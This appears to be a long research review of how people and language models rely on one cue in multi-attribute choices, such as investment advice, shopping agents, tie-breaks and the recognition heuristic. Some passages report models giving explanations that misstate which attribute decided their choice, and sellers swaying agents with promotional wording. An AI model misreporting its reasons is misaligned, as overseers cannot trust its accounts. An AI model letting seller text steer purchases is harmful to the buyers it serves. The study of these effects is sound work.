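Assuming the worst about missing information may be a reasonable default outside the laboratory. Jekel and colleagues cite several studies, including one from 1978 by Yates, Jagacinski and Faber, in which people treated missing information as bad news when the context suggested that someone had withheld it. In *More than Meets the Eye*, people evaluated televisions from descriptions of varying completeness and liked a television less the more information was missing.

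Noticing that information is missing can also make people rely less on what remains, which is the opposite of falling back on a single cue. In *Inference Effects without Inference Making*, Simmons and Lynch (1991) showed people products described by a single attribute and varied the descriptions of competing brands to change which other attributes seemed to be missing. When people thought more about the missing attributes, they rated the products lower, and the described attribute influenced their ratings less.

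But in a 1992 experiment reviewed by Burke (2006) in *Missing Information and Discounting*, some participants didn't notice that information was missing, so they failed to moderate their judgments or their confidence. In another, from 1988, people were more confident when asked to infer the missing values. Burke suggests that they may have treated their inferences as information without allowing for error, which is the mistake of the employer who was 85% sure. In Burke's own experiment, 125 students rated a computer or a carpet cleaner with one of its four attributes marked "N/A". The more confident they were in their guess about the missing attribute, the less they lowered their rating of the product.

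People can also discount a cue that is fully available but hard to read. Shah and Oppenheimer (2007), in *Easy does it*, found that participants gave a consumer review more weight when it was in a clear font. If participants could still read the less clear font, it removed no information, so they had no reason to shift weight to other cues.

### Gaps in different places

The closest human parallel to a single-cue fallback seems to arise when each option is missing something different. *The Effects of Incomplete Information on Consumer Choice* (Kivetz and Simonson, 2000) describes a 1974 experiment on this by Paul Slovic and Douglas MacPhillamy. Participants saw pairs of imaginary high-school students and predicted the difference in their college grades. Both students might have a score for English, while only student A had one for quantitative aptitude and only student B had one for the need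 to achieve success. Regressions on the predictions showed that participants gave a dimension more weight when both students had a score on it than when only one did.

Under the formula, if all the attributes have equal weights and equal correlations, a score should get the same weight whether one student has it or both do. This assumes the judge knows what an average score is. Someone who can't tell whether 62 is a good aptitude score has some reason to rely more on English, where both students have scores and the higher one is obviously better.

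Kivetz and Simonson gave their participants the typical range of each attribute, which removes much of this justification, but the shared attribute still dominated their choices. They described three portable computers, each with one attribute missing, so that any two had exactly one attribute in common. A was better than B on the attribute those two shared, B was better than C on theirs, and C was better than A on theirs. Of 94 people who made all three choices, 26 (28%) chose A over B, B over C and C over A, while only one made the opposite three choices. The same circular pattern appeared in 14% of people for yogurts and 12% for cordless phones, and again almost nobody showed the reverse. Each product was missing the same attribute in every comparison, so any consistent way of filling in the missing values would have ranked the three in order.

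The participants' explanations suggest that they formed a preference from the shared attribute, which was easy to compare, and then interpreted the gaps to suit it. In one study, 115 museum visitors wrote down their reasons before choosing between health clubs, yogurts and phones. They used a missing value as a reason against an option 20% of the time when the option was worse on the shared attribute, and 10% of the time when the same option was better on it. They dismissed the gap as unimportant 1% of the time in the first case and 12% in the second. One visitor wrote, "Usually driving time is not a problem for me." A list of reasons written this way would make the choice appear to rest on several attributes when one had largely decided it.

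The effect was weaker among people who thought about the importance of the attributes before choosing. But knowing how important the attributes are does not always lead people to weigh more of them. In *Implicit Task Structure Guides Multi-Attribute Decision Making in Naturalistic Contexts*, Kara, Jagadish and colleagues gave 123 people everyday decision problems. A single-cue model described their choices best when they knew which cue mattered more, and an equal-weighting model described them best when they knew only which direction each cue pointed.

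### Answering an easier question

A judgment can rest on one cue even when no evidence is missing. In *Representativeness Revisited* (2002), Kahneman and Frederick used the term attribute substitution for cases in which a person means to judge one property but instead judges another that comes to mind more easily. *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (Kahneman, 2003) illustrates this with a survey that asked students how happy they were with their lives and how many dates they had had in the past month. The correlation between the answers was 0.12 when the happiness question came first and 0.66 when the dating question came first. The students knew just as much about their lives in either order. Kahneman's interpretation is that the dating question brought their love lives to mind, and they reported their feelings about that without noticing that they were answering a different question.

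Someone who deliberately uses a university's name to estimate a missing test score knows the name is a stand-in and can trust it less when it is a poor one. People who substitute make no such adjustment, as an experiment that Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1973 shows. Psychology graduate students read a sketch of "Tom W.", an orderly and rather unsociable student, and ranked nine fields by how likely he was to be studying each. The instructions said that the sketch came from personality tests of dubious validity. A cue with almost no validity deserves almost no weight, so the ranking should have followed the sizes of the fields. Instead, it had a correlation of −0.63 with the estimated sizes and 0.98 with another group's ranking of how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each field.

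Restoring the missing test score helps show whether an employer was using the university as a stand-in for it or answering the easier question of which university is more impressive. An employer who was using a stand-in no longer needs one, so the university's weight should return to 0.2. If the employer was answering the easier question, the score may change the judgment very little.

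## How many attributes do models use when nothing is missing?

A model can fall back on one cue only if it weighs several when nothing is missing. If it already ignores most of a complete description, deleting the ignored parts does not change its choice, and missing information cannot explain why it uses so few attributes. Most of the evidence on complete descriptions comes from investment advice, where some models have relied almost entirely on one attribute and others have used at least six.

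### Advice for a thousand invented investors

Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, invented 1,000 clients and asked four OpenAI models to invest each client's money. The models were GPT-4o, from 2024, and the newer GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano. Each client's profile included age, income, savings, debts, dependants, education, marital status, investment experience, time horizon and stated risk tolerance, from "conservative" to "aggressive". The model chose from 20 products, such as index funds, Treasury bonds and savings accounts, gave each a percentage of the money, and explained how the profile led to its choices.

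The profiles covered the full range of every attribute, and the attributes were almost uncorrelated, so a 30-year-old was about as likely to have large savings as a 70-year-old. Among real clients, savings rise with age, which makes it hard to tell which of the two influenced the advice.

For each type of investment, Ross and Lo then fitted a simpler statistical model that predicted the recommended percentage from the profile. This gave each attribute a share s of the total importance, roughly how much of the variation in the advice it accounted for. The concentration index is the sum of the squared shares:

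FC = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

Economists use the same formula to measure how much a few firms dominate a market. The index is 1 if one attribute has all the importance, and 1/k if k attributes share it equally.

If one attribute has 88% of the importance, its squared share contributes 0.77 to the index. The other attributes add at most 0.01, so the index is between 0.77 and 0.79 however they divide the remaining 12%. If the leading attribute has 57%, it contributes only 0.32. The index is then 0.51 if a single other attribute has the remaining 43%, but 0.34 if ten attributes share it equally. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally important attributes that would produce the same value. That number is about 1.3 for an index of 0.78 and about 2.9 for 0.34.

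For the percentage in stocks, GPT-4o had an index of 0.78, and risk tolerance had a share of 88%. Together, these figures mean that no other attribute had a share above about 6%. The simpler model accounted for 88% of the variation in GPT-4o's advice, so the index describes most of what GPT-4o did. Ross and Lo call this pattern heuristic collapse, in which a decision with many relevant factors is reduced to a few conspicuous ones. Unlike a single-cue fallback, it occurs when no information is missing.

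Ross and Lo put the share of risk tolerance at 57–88% across most models. That range fits GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Nano, but their detailed results give lower shares for the other two:

| Model | Stocks | Stocks, with web search | Bonds | Bonds, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 80.8% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 61.8% | 57.6% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.1% | 51.9% | 43.1% |
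| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 62.5% | 38.9% | 45.5% |

GPT-5.4 also changed its main attribute to suit the question. For cash and savings, it relied most on the client's liquid assets (a 30% share), whereas GPT-4o again relied most on risk tolerance (82%).

Ross and Lo repeated the test but required web searches for interest rates, market performance and economic conditions. GPT-4o's index fell by 65% for cash and savings and 45% for tax-advantaged accounts, and barely changed for bonds. They report a 16% rise for stocks, which is hard to reconcile with the table. If risk tolerance had a share of 81%, the index could be at most 0.69, down from 0.78.

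A model with a lower index after a web search is not necessarily using the profile more carefully. With search, the simpler models also predicted most of GPT-4o's advice less well, so some of that advice may just have become more erratic. The three GPT-5.4 models gave different clients more similar portfolios when they searched, perhaps because the search results led them to recommend the same popular products.

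### A small share is not the same as no influence

Importance shares depend on which clients the researchers invent. Suppose a model recommends 12 percentage points more in stocks for each step up in risk tolerance and 0.4 points less for each year of age. If the attributes are uncorrelated, each one's contribution to the variation in the advice is its squared weight times its variance. With four equally common risk levels and ages spread evenly from 25 to 75, risk tolerance contributes 12² × 1.25 = 180 and age contributes 0.4² × 208 = 33. Risk tolerance then has a share of 84%, and the index is 0.74.

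If the same model sees only clients from the two middle risk levels, risk tolerance contributes 12² × 0.25 = 36, its share drops to 52% and the index drops to 0.50, although the model follows the same rule. Even in the first group, the model doesn't ignore age, since a 75-year-old gets 20 points less in stocks than a 25-year-old with the same risk tolerance. Income, by contrast, ranged from $15,000 to $920,000 in Ross and Lo's profiles, so a narrow range can't explain why it counted for so little.

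A high index can also reflect good judgment. GPT-4o's index for tax-advantaged accounts, such as college savings plans, was 0.70 because its recommendation depended mostly on whether the client was saving for education, and a college savings plan is of little use to a client who isn't.

Another study of investment advice, *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026), found a wider range of influences by testing whether each attribute changed the recommendation at all. GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 chose among portfolios with 30%, 60% or 90% in stocks for 1,000 invented clients. Risk tolerance and time horizon had by far the strongest effects, but the client's goal, income, age and marital status also affected all three models' choices. With 5,000 choices per model, even a trivial effect might be statistically significant, but some of these were large. Raising a client's income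 from $50,000 to $300,000 multiplied the odds of a riskier portfolio by 10 for GPT 5.5 and by 2.8 for Claude Opus 4.7.

Advice also depends on more than one attribute when people describe their finances in their own words. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 prompts written by 952 Americans. The recommended percentage in stocks fell with age after 45 and was lower when a prompt mentioned uncertainty about the economy.

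Yet one answer can override all the others. In some of the data behind *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor*, notably GPT 5.5's, every client with a "conservative" risk tolerance got the safest portfolio, whatever the other eight attributes were. In October 2026, *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues) reported the same pattern on a finer scale. The researchers described 100 real households to seven models, once for each possible answer, from 0 to 10, to a question about willingness to take risks. At 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any of the 100, regardless of age, wealth or time horizon. At 10, the seven models recommended an average of 85% in stocks to clients under 40 and 55% to those aged 60 and over. Age therefore mattered a great deal for clients who were willing to take risks and not at all for some who weren't, which a single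 importance share doesn't show.

### How much weight does risk tolerance deserve?

In the simplest theory of investing, it deserves all of it. Robert Merton and Paul Samuelson showed in 1969 that, under certain assumptions, the best proportion to hold in stocks is

(expected return on stocks − safe return) / (risk aversion × variance of stock returns)

If stocks return five percentage points more than a safe investment and the variance is 0.04, an investor with a risk aversion of 2 should hold 62.5% in stocks, and one with a risk aversion of 5 should hold 25%. Age and income do not appear in the formula, so an adviser who followed it would have a concentration index of 1. Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2014) point out in *Retail Financial Advice* that richer theories include other attributes, such as age and the riskiness of the client's earnings.

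Ross and Lo argue that an adviser must consider a client's capacity to take risks as well as their willingness. A retired client who needs the money in two years may be willing to take risks but can't wait for the market to recover from a fall. They argue that no single attribute should come close to determining a client's portfolio, though they don't claim to know the right portfolio for each client. This seems a fair criticism of GPT-4o's advice on stocks, but it is less convincing for GPT-5.4, where risk tolerance accounted for just over half of the importance.

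A better reason to give risk tolerance less weight is that people's answers about it are unreliable. A US survey asked 3,712 households the same question about it in 2007 and 2009, and 41% chose a different answer the second time. Bakshi and colleagues took 800 households from this survey and asked the seven models for advice twice, changing only the risk answer. For households that had changed their answer, the recommended percentage in stocks moved by 24 to 35 points, depending on the model. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by 0.6 to 4.2 points.

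Part of that movement is legitimate, because the answer does tell an adviser something. To estimate how much, Bakshi and colleagues treated it as a true attitude plus random noise, like the noisy test score in the hiring example. The weight the answer deserves, once the adviser knows the client's other details, is

λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two answers (0.47), and R² is the share of the variation in answers that age, income, wealth and education predict (0.21). This gives λ = 0.33, so an adviser should treat a one-level difference in the answer as a third of a level in the underlying attitude and rely on the other details for the rest.

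The models made little or no allowance for unreliable answers. Five of the seven responded about as strongly to the answers whether or not the prompt said they were very reliable. The other two responded less strongly without that statement, Claude Haiku 5.5 at 89% of its strength with the statement and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 77%. If each model's response to answers described as very reliable shows how it would treat a client's true attitude, the advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as it should have.

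That estimate falls if the answers are more reliable than they appear, which is possible because the 2008 financial crisis came between the two surveys and some people may really have changed their minds. At a reliability of 0.8, higher than any single-question retest Bakshi and colleagues know of, the excess nearly disappears for Claude Sonnet 5.5, but the other six models still move 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as they should.

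Using more attributes doesn't always improve the advice. When Bakshi and colleagues warned the models that the risk answers were unreliable, several shifted weight to the client's age, and the average recommended stock allocation for clients who had refused to take any financial risk rose from 4% to 22%. Some of those clients may have answered carelessly, but others meant what they said.

GPT-4o may have relied too heavily on one client attribute, but human advisers aren't an obvious standard of balance either. Foerster and colleagues studied about 10,000 Canadian advisers and 800,000 of their clients. The most risk-tolerant clients held an average of 80% in risky assets and the least tolerant 40%, but all the recorded client characteristics together explained only 13% of the variation. Adding the adviser's identity raised this to 32%, and the best predictor of a client's portfolio was the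 adviser's own portfolio.

### Choices between four-attribute profiles

Investment advice may encourage models to use few attributes because the word "aggressive" in a client's profile nearly determines which portfolio to recommend. Freedman and Toni used four-attribute profiles with no such hint. These profiles described drugs, public policies or software. The drugs, for instance, were described by their efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each option was ahead on at least one attribute, so the models always had to make a trade-off.

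Freedman and Toni fitted their equation to choices on 400 such problems and tested it on 100 others, varying the order of the options and attributes. The equation predicted 80.4% of the test choices correctly, compared with 69% for a rule that weighted all four attributes equally and 63% for a rule that counted which option was ahead on more attributes. The models therefore treated some attributes as more important than others, and the size of an option's lead on an attribute probably mattered too.

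Qwen3-14B used all four attributes when it chose between policies. Effectiveness had 40% of the total weight, compliance and safety about 22% each, and ease of implementation 16%. The concentration index for these weights is 0.28, close to the minimum of 0.25 for four attributes. Squaring the weights first, which is closer to how Ross and Lo measured importance, gives about 0.39, still half the figure for GPT-4o's stock advice. The other three attributes together could outweigh effectiveness, so the rule was compensatory.

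The models also largely ignored an attribute that was irrelevant to the decision. Freedman and Toni replaced the drugs' durability with the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border. According to the fitted equation, the irrelevant attribute was the strongest influence in fewer than 2% of choices. The relevant attributes still differed in this test, so the results don't show what happens when they are equal.

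### Can a model report which cue it used?

Risk tolerance accounted for most of the variation in GPT-4o's portfolio advice. But its explanations often tied the percentages to other details of the client's profile as well, so a reader could easily have mistaken the advice for a balanced assessment.

In Freedman and Toni's study, the attribute that the models named matched the equation's strongest contributor 61% of the time. Random naming would match 25% of the time, but that baseline is too low because the models named the attribute straight after choosing an option, so they only needed one that made the choice look reasonable. If the levels in the profiles were evenly distributed, picking any attribute on which the chosen option was ahead would match roughly 55% of the time. The 61% average is not much higher than that, but results varied widely. GPT-5-mini matched 85% of the time on policies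 when it reasoned before answering, while GPT-5-nano matched only 37% of the time on software without reasoning first.

Many of the mismatches occurred when the two strongest contributors were nearly equal. In the quarter of choices where they were closest, the named attribute differed from the equation's strongest contributor 42% of the time, compared with 11% where they were furthest apart. Naming safety when efficacy contributed very slightly more is not seriously misleading.

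Other disagreements mattered more, since deleting the equation's attribute changed 59.2% of the disputed choices, while deleting the named attribute changed 36.0%. The 36.0% probably overstates the named attribute's influence, because two answers to the same problem differed about 27% of the time, on average across the models tested, when only the order of the information or the random sampling had changed. Setting the named attribute to medium for both options, instead of deleting it, changed the choice 30.6% of the time, barely above that 27%.

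Models do no better at reporting which documents they relied on. In a test from *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B correctly identified which of several documents its answer depended on most for only 26% of 200 questions. *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations* (Li, Xu and Li, 2025) tested nine models on predictions in fields such as healthcare and finance. Some predicted accurately but relied on different factors from the ones they listed.

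Explanations can still be useful without identifying the main cue every time. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps a second model predict its answer to a similar case. They measured the gain as a proportion of the greatest possible improvement:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

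The gain from an explanation is the share of prediction errors it removes, so raising accuracy from 70% to 79% is a gain of 30%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. But between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five of the models making the predictions. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight, citing a principle of not intervening, but swerved when the men and women changed places.

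Training can make such reports more accurate. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary people, each with randomly generated weights on five attributes of, say, a flat or a refrigerator. The model saw examples of their choices but not the weights. The weights it then reported using had a correlation of 0.54 with those inferred from its choices. After further training on correct reports for half of the people, the correlation for the other half rose to 0.74. GPT-4o could not have guessed the weights without any of this training, since its answers then had a correlation of only 0.10 with them.

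An attribute that a model names is reasonable to test first, but the experiment also has to vary factors the model did not name. Freedman and Toni's prompt listed the four attributes and asked for one of them, so a model whose choice had depended on which option came first could not report that.

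## What decides between products once their main attributes are equal?

When two products have the same rating and price, language models often choose based on a promotional phrase or the order in which they saw the products. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested 17 models as shopping agents in a mock online shop. Each agent had two product pages open and had to put the better product in the cart. In two thirds of the trials, the researchers added one of ten phrases to one of the pages, such as "This product is a best seller!" or "Buy 1 Get 1 Free".

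The researchers ran over 80,000 trials, most of them with three sets of 50 product pairs. The unmatched pairs were similar products as the shop listed them, with ratings up to ten percentage points apart and prices up to 50% apart. The equal-rating pairs were a new selection of products with equal ratings but different prices. To create the fully matched pairs, the researchers changed the displayed prices of the equal-rating pairs so that these were equal too.

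They report each effect as a difference in percentage points. If being cheaper has an effect of 30 points, the agent buys the cheaper product about 65% of the time and the more expensive one 35%. Each cell below gives the effect for the unmatched pairs, then the equal-rating pairs and, for phrases and viewing order, the fully matched pairs:

| Model | Higher rating | Lower price | Promotional phrase | Viewed first |
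|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65 | 30, 93 | 1, 2, 10 | 5, −2, −13 |
| GPT-5 | 62 | 25, 76 | 13, 22, 53 | 17, −2, −5 |
| o3 | 78 | 15, 83 | 8, 19, 48 | 13, −1, −4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49 | 34, 75 | 31, 37, 56 | −2, −11, −47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47 | 33, 20 | 37, 44, 56 | −9, −38, −24 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 3 | −1, 1 | 1, −2, 0 | 89, 92, 93 |

Once the ratings were equal, Llama 4 Maverick almost always bought the cheaper product. The price effect grew by more than 17 points in 12 of the 17 models, though some of that growth may come from the change in products. The unmatched pairs were neighbours in a list sorted by price, while the equal-rating pairs could be up to ten places apart, so their price gaps were probably larger. A change in products cannot explain differences between the equal-rating and fully matched pairs, which used the same products. The effect of a phrase on GPT-5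 rose from 22 points in the equal-rating pairs to 53 in the fully matched ones.

Viewing order had a significant effect on four models in the unmatched pairs and on 13 in the fully matched ones. Twelve of those 13 favoured the product they saw second.

Several models don't fit the pattern. Viewing order lost influence on GPT-5, o3 and Llama 4 Scout. Claude Sonnet 4 responded less to price when the ratings were equal. GPT-4.1 Nano bought whichever product it saw first about 95% of the time in every condition, so it wasn't weighing attributes to begin with. In the fully matched pairs, neither phrases nor viewing order had a large effect on Llama 4 Maverick, so it must have chosen mostly by something else, perhaps the titles and descriptions, or chosen inconsistently.

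Thirty people also made 50 choices each between the unmatched pairs. The four cues shifted their choices by only 4 to 10 points, and only the effect of the phrases was statistically significant. Nobody tested people on the matched pairs, so we don't know whether phrases would have gained as much influence over them.

### The same jump without a change of strategy

Cherep and colleagues think that the agents rank the cues: they go by rating if they can, then by price, and then by lesser cues such as phrases. That would resemble take-the-best. But an agent that always weighs rating and price in the same way can produce the same jump. Suppose it follows this rule:

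log-odds of choosing A = 4 × rating + 2 × price

Each term is 1 if A is better on that attribute, −1 if A is worse and 0 if the two products are equal. The rule gives these probabilities of choosing A:

| | A is cheaper | A is more expensive | Price effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A has the higher rating | 99.8% | 88.1% | 12 points |
| Ratings are equal | 88.1% | 11.9% | 76 points |
| A has the lower rating | 11.9% | 0.2% | 12 points |

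The price effect is more than six times as large when the ratings match, even though being cheaper rather than more expensive adds 4 to the log-odds in every row. As before, a fixed weight changes choices most when the agent would otherwise be undecided. The methods paper *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* describes the general problem that an interaction between two causes can appear or disappear with the scale of measurement, particularly if the outcome is a yes-or-no choice.

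The published effects allow a rough test of whether the weights stayed the same. In the fully matched pairs, a phrase is the only one of the main cues left, apart from viewing order. If its effect is e, written as a fraction, its weight is

w = ln((1 + e) / (1 − e))

For GPT-5, e is 0.53 and w is 1.19. A weight of 2.30 on price then reproduces GPT-5's price effect of 76 points in the equal-rating pairs. With both weights fixed, a phrase should have an effect of 22 points in those pairs, and that is what the experiment found. The same calculation works for the other three models that viewing order did not significantly affect in either matched set:

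| Model | Phrase effect, prices equal | Phrase effect predicted when prices differ | Phrase effect observed when prices differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 53 | 22 | 22 |
| o3 | 48 | 14 | 19 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10 | 1 | 2 |

This treats all phrases and all price gaps alike, so the exact match for GPT-5 is partly luck. Still, most of the jump can be explained without a change of strategy. Under a strict ranking of cues, phrases would have no influence when prices differ, but they do influence GPT-5 and o3 in those cases.

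The unmatched pairs fit less well. With a rating weight of 2.9, which reproduces GPT-5's rating effect, the other two weights predict effects of 37 points for price and 26 for phrases, but the observed effects were 25 and 13. GPT-5 may have given ratings some priority after all. But these were different products, and their rating gaps varied. When the gap is large, the other cues can hardly change the choice, so using a single average weight for ratings can overstate the predicted effects of the other cues.

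Cherep and colleagues refit their data with a logistic model, and the new effects correlated at 0.93 with the original ones. This supports their statistics but doesn't settle whether the weight on price changes when ratings are equal, because they still compared effects in percentage points, where a fixed rule produces the same jump. A better test would estimate the weight on price in log-odds for the same products, once with different ratings and once with equal ratings. Cherep and colleagues also used GPT-4o to look for deciding factors in the agents' written reasoning. The attributes the agents mentioned were consistent with the measured effects, but the full ranking was hard to see in the reasoning.

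### Do models respond to the size of a difference?

Varying the size of the price gap is another way to tell the two explanations apart. A rule of always choosing the cheaper product treats a gap of one dollar like a gap of a hundred, whereas a weighted sum can respond more to the larger gap. In a separate experiment with a wider range of gaps, Cherep and colleagues found that a price advantage made a product more popular but a larger advantage added little. They interpret this as a nearly all-or-nothing response. However, a weighted sum also produces a plateau once the agent chooses the cheaper product almost every time. A plateau is therefore evidence for a simple rule only if it occurs while the agent's choices are still mixed, for example when it chooses the cheaper product 75% of the time.

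Other experiments found more gradual responses. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, showed agents eight listings that were identical except that one was cheaper. With a 1% discount, GPT-4o failed to choose the cheaper listing in more than 25% of trials and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in more than 63%. With a 10% discount, agents made this mistake much less often. When one listing had a rating 0.1 higher than the rest, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 29% of the time. An agent that decided by the first cue that differed between listings would always choose the better one, unless it misread the screenshot.

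Newer models show the same gradual response when choosing hotels. Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, gave 28 models 1,800 choices between pairs of real New York hotels, each in both orders, and fitted a logistic equation to the choices. Of the 21 models that clearly preferred lower prices, 10 were best described by a steady decline in a hotel's appeal per dollar and 10 by a steady decline per percentage increase, with one tie. Two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma3 4B, behaved as if they had a threshold, with price making no difference up to about $200 a night and more expensive hotels being avoided. Weights fitted to pairs of hotels also predicted 42–52% of choices among five, compared with 20% by chance. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, doubling the price of the better product relative to the standard one reduced its share of choices by only 15 percentage points on average.

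But fixed weights cannot explain everything. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) had GPT-5.4-nano choose between online tools, such as services for sending email or booking meetings. When the listings were identical, the model chose the first tool 72 percentage points more often than the second. The gap was 47 points when the listings were equivalent but worded differently, and zero when only one tool covered the region or language the task required. A fixed preference for the first listing could produce these three results, but not what happened when Wang added praise to a tool whose numerical limit was too small for the task. The gap became −71 points, with the model strongly favouring the second listing. A fixed weight cannot change sign, so the way the model used position must have changed in this case.

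### When does the tie-break matter?

If two products are equally good for the buyer, it doesn't matter which one the agent picks. An agent that always picks the second product serves the buyer as well as one that picks at random.

Products with equal ratings and prices can still differ in quality. One page in the shop showed a rating of 70% based on two reviews, which is much weaker evidence than 70% from two thousand. The researchers also created the fully matched pairs by changing a price, so the originally more expensive product may well have been the better buy. Fifteen of the 17 models leaned towards it, by up to 15 points, although none of these effects was significant on its own. Perhaps the models responded to some difference in quality that the ratings did not capture. Each agent had up to ten actions and could have scrolled down the page for more information, but most decided quickly.

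Choosing by position is no worse than a coin toss if the order is random, but it can cost the buyer more if the platform puts its most profitable products in the favoured position. Kireyev found that five small models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, chose the first-listed hotel 88–100% of the time whatever the hotels were like, so a platform could steer nearly all of their bookings by changing the order.

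Larger models consider the products but still favour certain positions. According to the weights Allouah and colleagues estimated, if all eight products were identical, Claude Sonnet 4 would pick the one at the bottom right 4.5% of the time and the one in the middle of the top row about five times as often. Telling the agents to ignore position did not help much. This also matters to the sellers of equally good products, because a consistent tie-break can give most of the sales to one of them.

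Unlike a position in the list, a phrase in the description can be a good reason to choose a product. Of two products at the same price, the one with free shipping costs less. In the shopping experiments, the phrases with the largest effects were a recommendation by the product-review site Wirecutter and "Buy 1 Get 1 Free". In the fully matched pairs, the "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" offer had an effect of 58 points for food and other consumables, where a second item is worth having. The effect was still 49 points for durable goods such as mirrors and cameras, where few buyers need two.

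### What is a deciding phrase worth?

A phrase can decide nearly every choice between equal products and still be worth almost nothing to the seller, because a small price difference may be enough to cancel it. In an audit from October 2026, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how large that difference is. They showed models pairs of headphones or coffee machines with the same price, rating and specifications, and added a sentence to one of them. Then they raised the price of that product until the model chose it only half the time. They balanced the order of the products and ran 113,472 trials with seven models. GPT-4o gave these results for headphones:

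| Added sentence | Chosen at equal price | Premium that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| "Each unit has a printed serial number on the housing." | 99% | 2.0% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | 1.6% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 100% | 12.9% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 100% | 19.8% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." | 72% | 22.3% |

For the last sentence, the other product carried the same fact in negative form, "1 out of 10 buyers returns it." At equal prices, the serial number looks as persuasive as the experts, but GPT-4o stops choosing the product with the serial number once it costs the customer more than a trivial amount extra. For the claim about 10,000 customers, GPT-4o accepts a premium of about $17 on a $130 pair of headphones. The sentence about low stock wins more often than the one about buyers who keep the product, but GPT-4o accepts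 a premium 14 times as large for the one about buyers. GPT-5's 53-point response to phrases therefore doesn't show how much more it would let a customer pay.

In price-sensitive models, a small price premium also cancels the advantage of being listed first. With two identical products and no added sentence, pricing the first one 1.0% higher was enough for GPT-4o, 1.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3.2% for Llama-3.3-70B. GPT-4o mini required 14%, and for Amazon's Nova Micro even 80% was not enough.

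If the weights are fixed, the premium that cancels a cue is

premium = weight of the cue / weight of a 1% price difference

so a large premium can mean that the cue is strong or that the model hardly cares about price. Nova Micro hardly cares. It chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when the difference was 10%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never did, and it also gave up the best-seller claim at a premium of 1.8% and the experts' recommendation at 1.6%.

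In the audit of GPT-4o, a premium of one percentage point lowered the log-odds by about 1.1 when neither product had an added sentence, but by only about 0.3 when one of them had the best-seller claim. This could mean that the claim makes the model less sensitive to price, which would contradict the assumption of fixed weights, but variation between products could account for most of the change. The premium that cancelled the claim ranged from 10% to more than 26%, and averaging steep curves that fall at different premiums gives a shallow curve.

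Paying extra for a best-seller can be reasonable, because if 10,000 customers really did choose the headphones, that is some evidence of quality. Buecheler and colleagues don't claim that the premium is irrational. But the seller writes the sales claim, and the agent may be unable to check it. Sellers can also have another model tailor a product's description to the agent. When Allouah and colleagues tried this, a single rewrite raised the product's market share by an average of 3 to 6 percentage points, depending on the buying agent. Most rewrites had no significant effect, but the largest gain was almost 24 points.

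Praise can also sway a model when the tools are not equal. Wang paired tools that could do a job with tools whose limits were too small for it. Without praise, GPT-5.4-nano chose the inadequate tool 16% of the time. Adding four kinds of praise to that tool's description raised this to 51%, though none of the praise made a claim about what the tool could do. In the worst case, the model chose a tool with a 5 MB limit for a 300 MB file 80% of the time. But it never chose a tool that lacked the required language or region, however much praise the description contained.

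## Do models choose the name they recognise when they know little else?

Language models strongly prefer a familiar name when the options are otherwise equal. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) asked three models to recommend one of ten skincare products with the same price, rating and ingredients. Only one of the brands was real, and the models chose it in all 670 trials. People similarly tend to choose the one option they recognise out of two. Psychologists call this the recognition heuristic, and it is the first step of take-the-best.

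### How knowing less can help

The recognition heuristic works if people mostly hear about things that score high on the quantity being judged. Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2002), in *Models of Ecological Rationality*, measure this by the recognition validity α, which is how often the recognised option is correct when a person recognises only one of the two. The knowledge validity β is the person's accuracy when they recognise both options. If they recognise neither, they have to guess.

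Suppose someone who has heard of 50 of the 100 largest German cities must pick the larger city in every possible pair. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.6, the results are:

| Cities recognised in the pair | Pairs | Chance of being right | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2,500 | 80% | 2,000 |
| Both | 1,225 | 60% | 735 |
| Neither | 1,225 | 50% | 612.5 |
| Total | 4,950 | 67.6% | 3,347.5 |

Someone who recognises all 100 cities can never use the heuristic and gets only 60% right. In general, a person who recognises n of N objects gets this share of the pairs right:

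f(n) = [2α·n(N − n) + ½·(N − n)(N − n − 1) + β·n(n − 1)] / [N(N − 1)]

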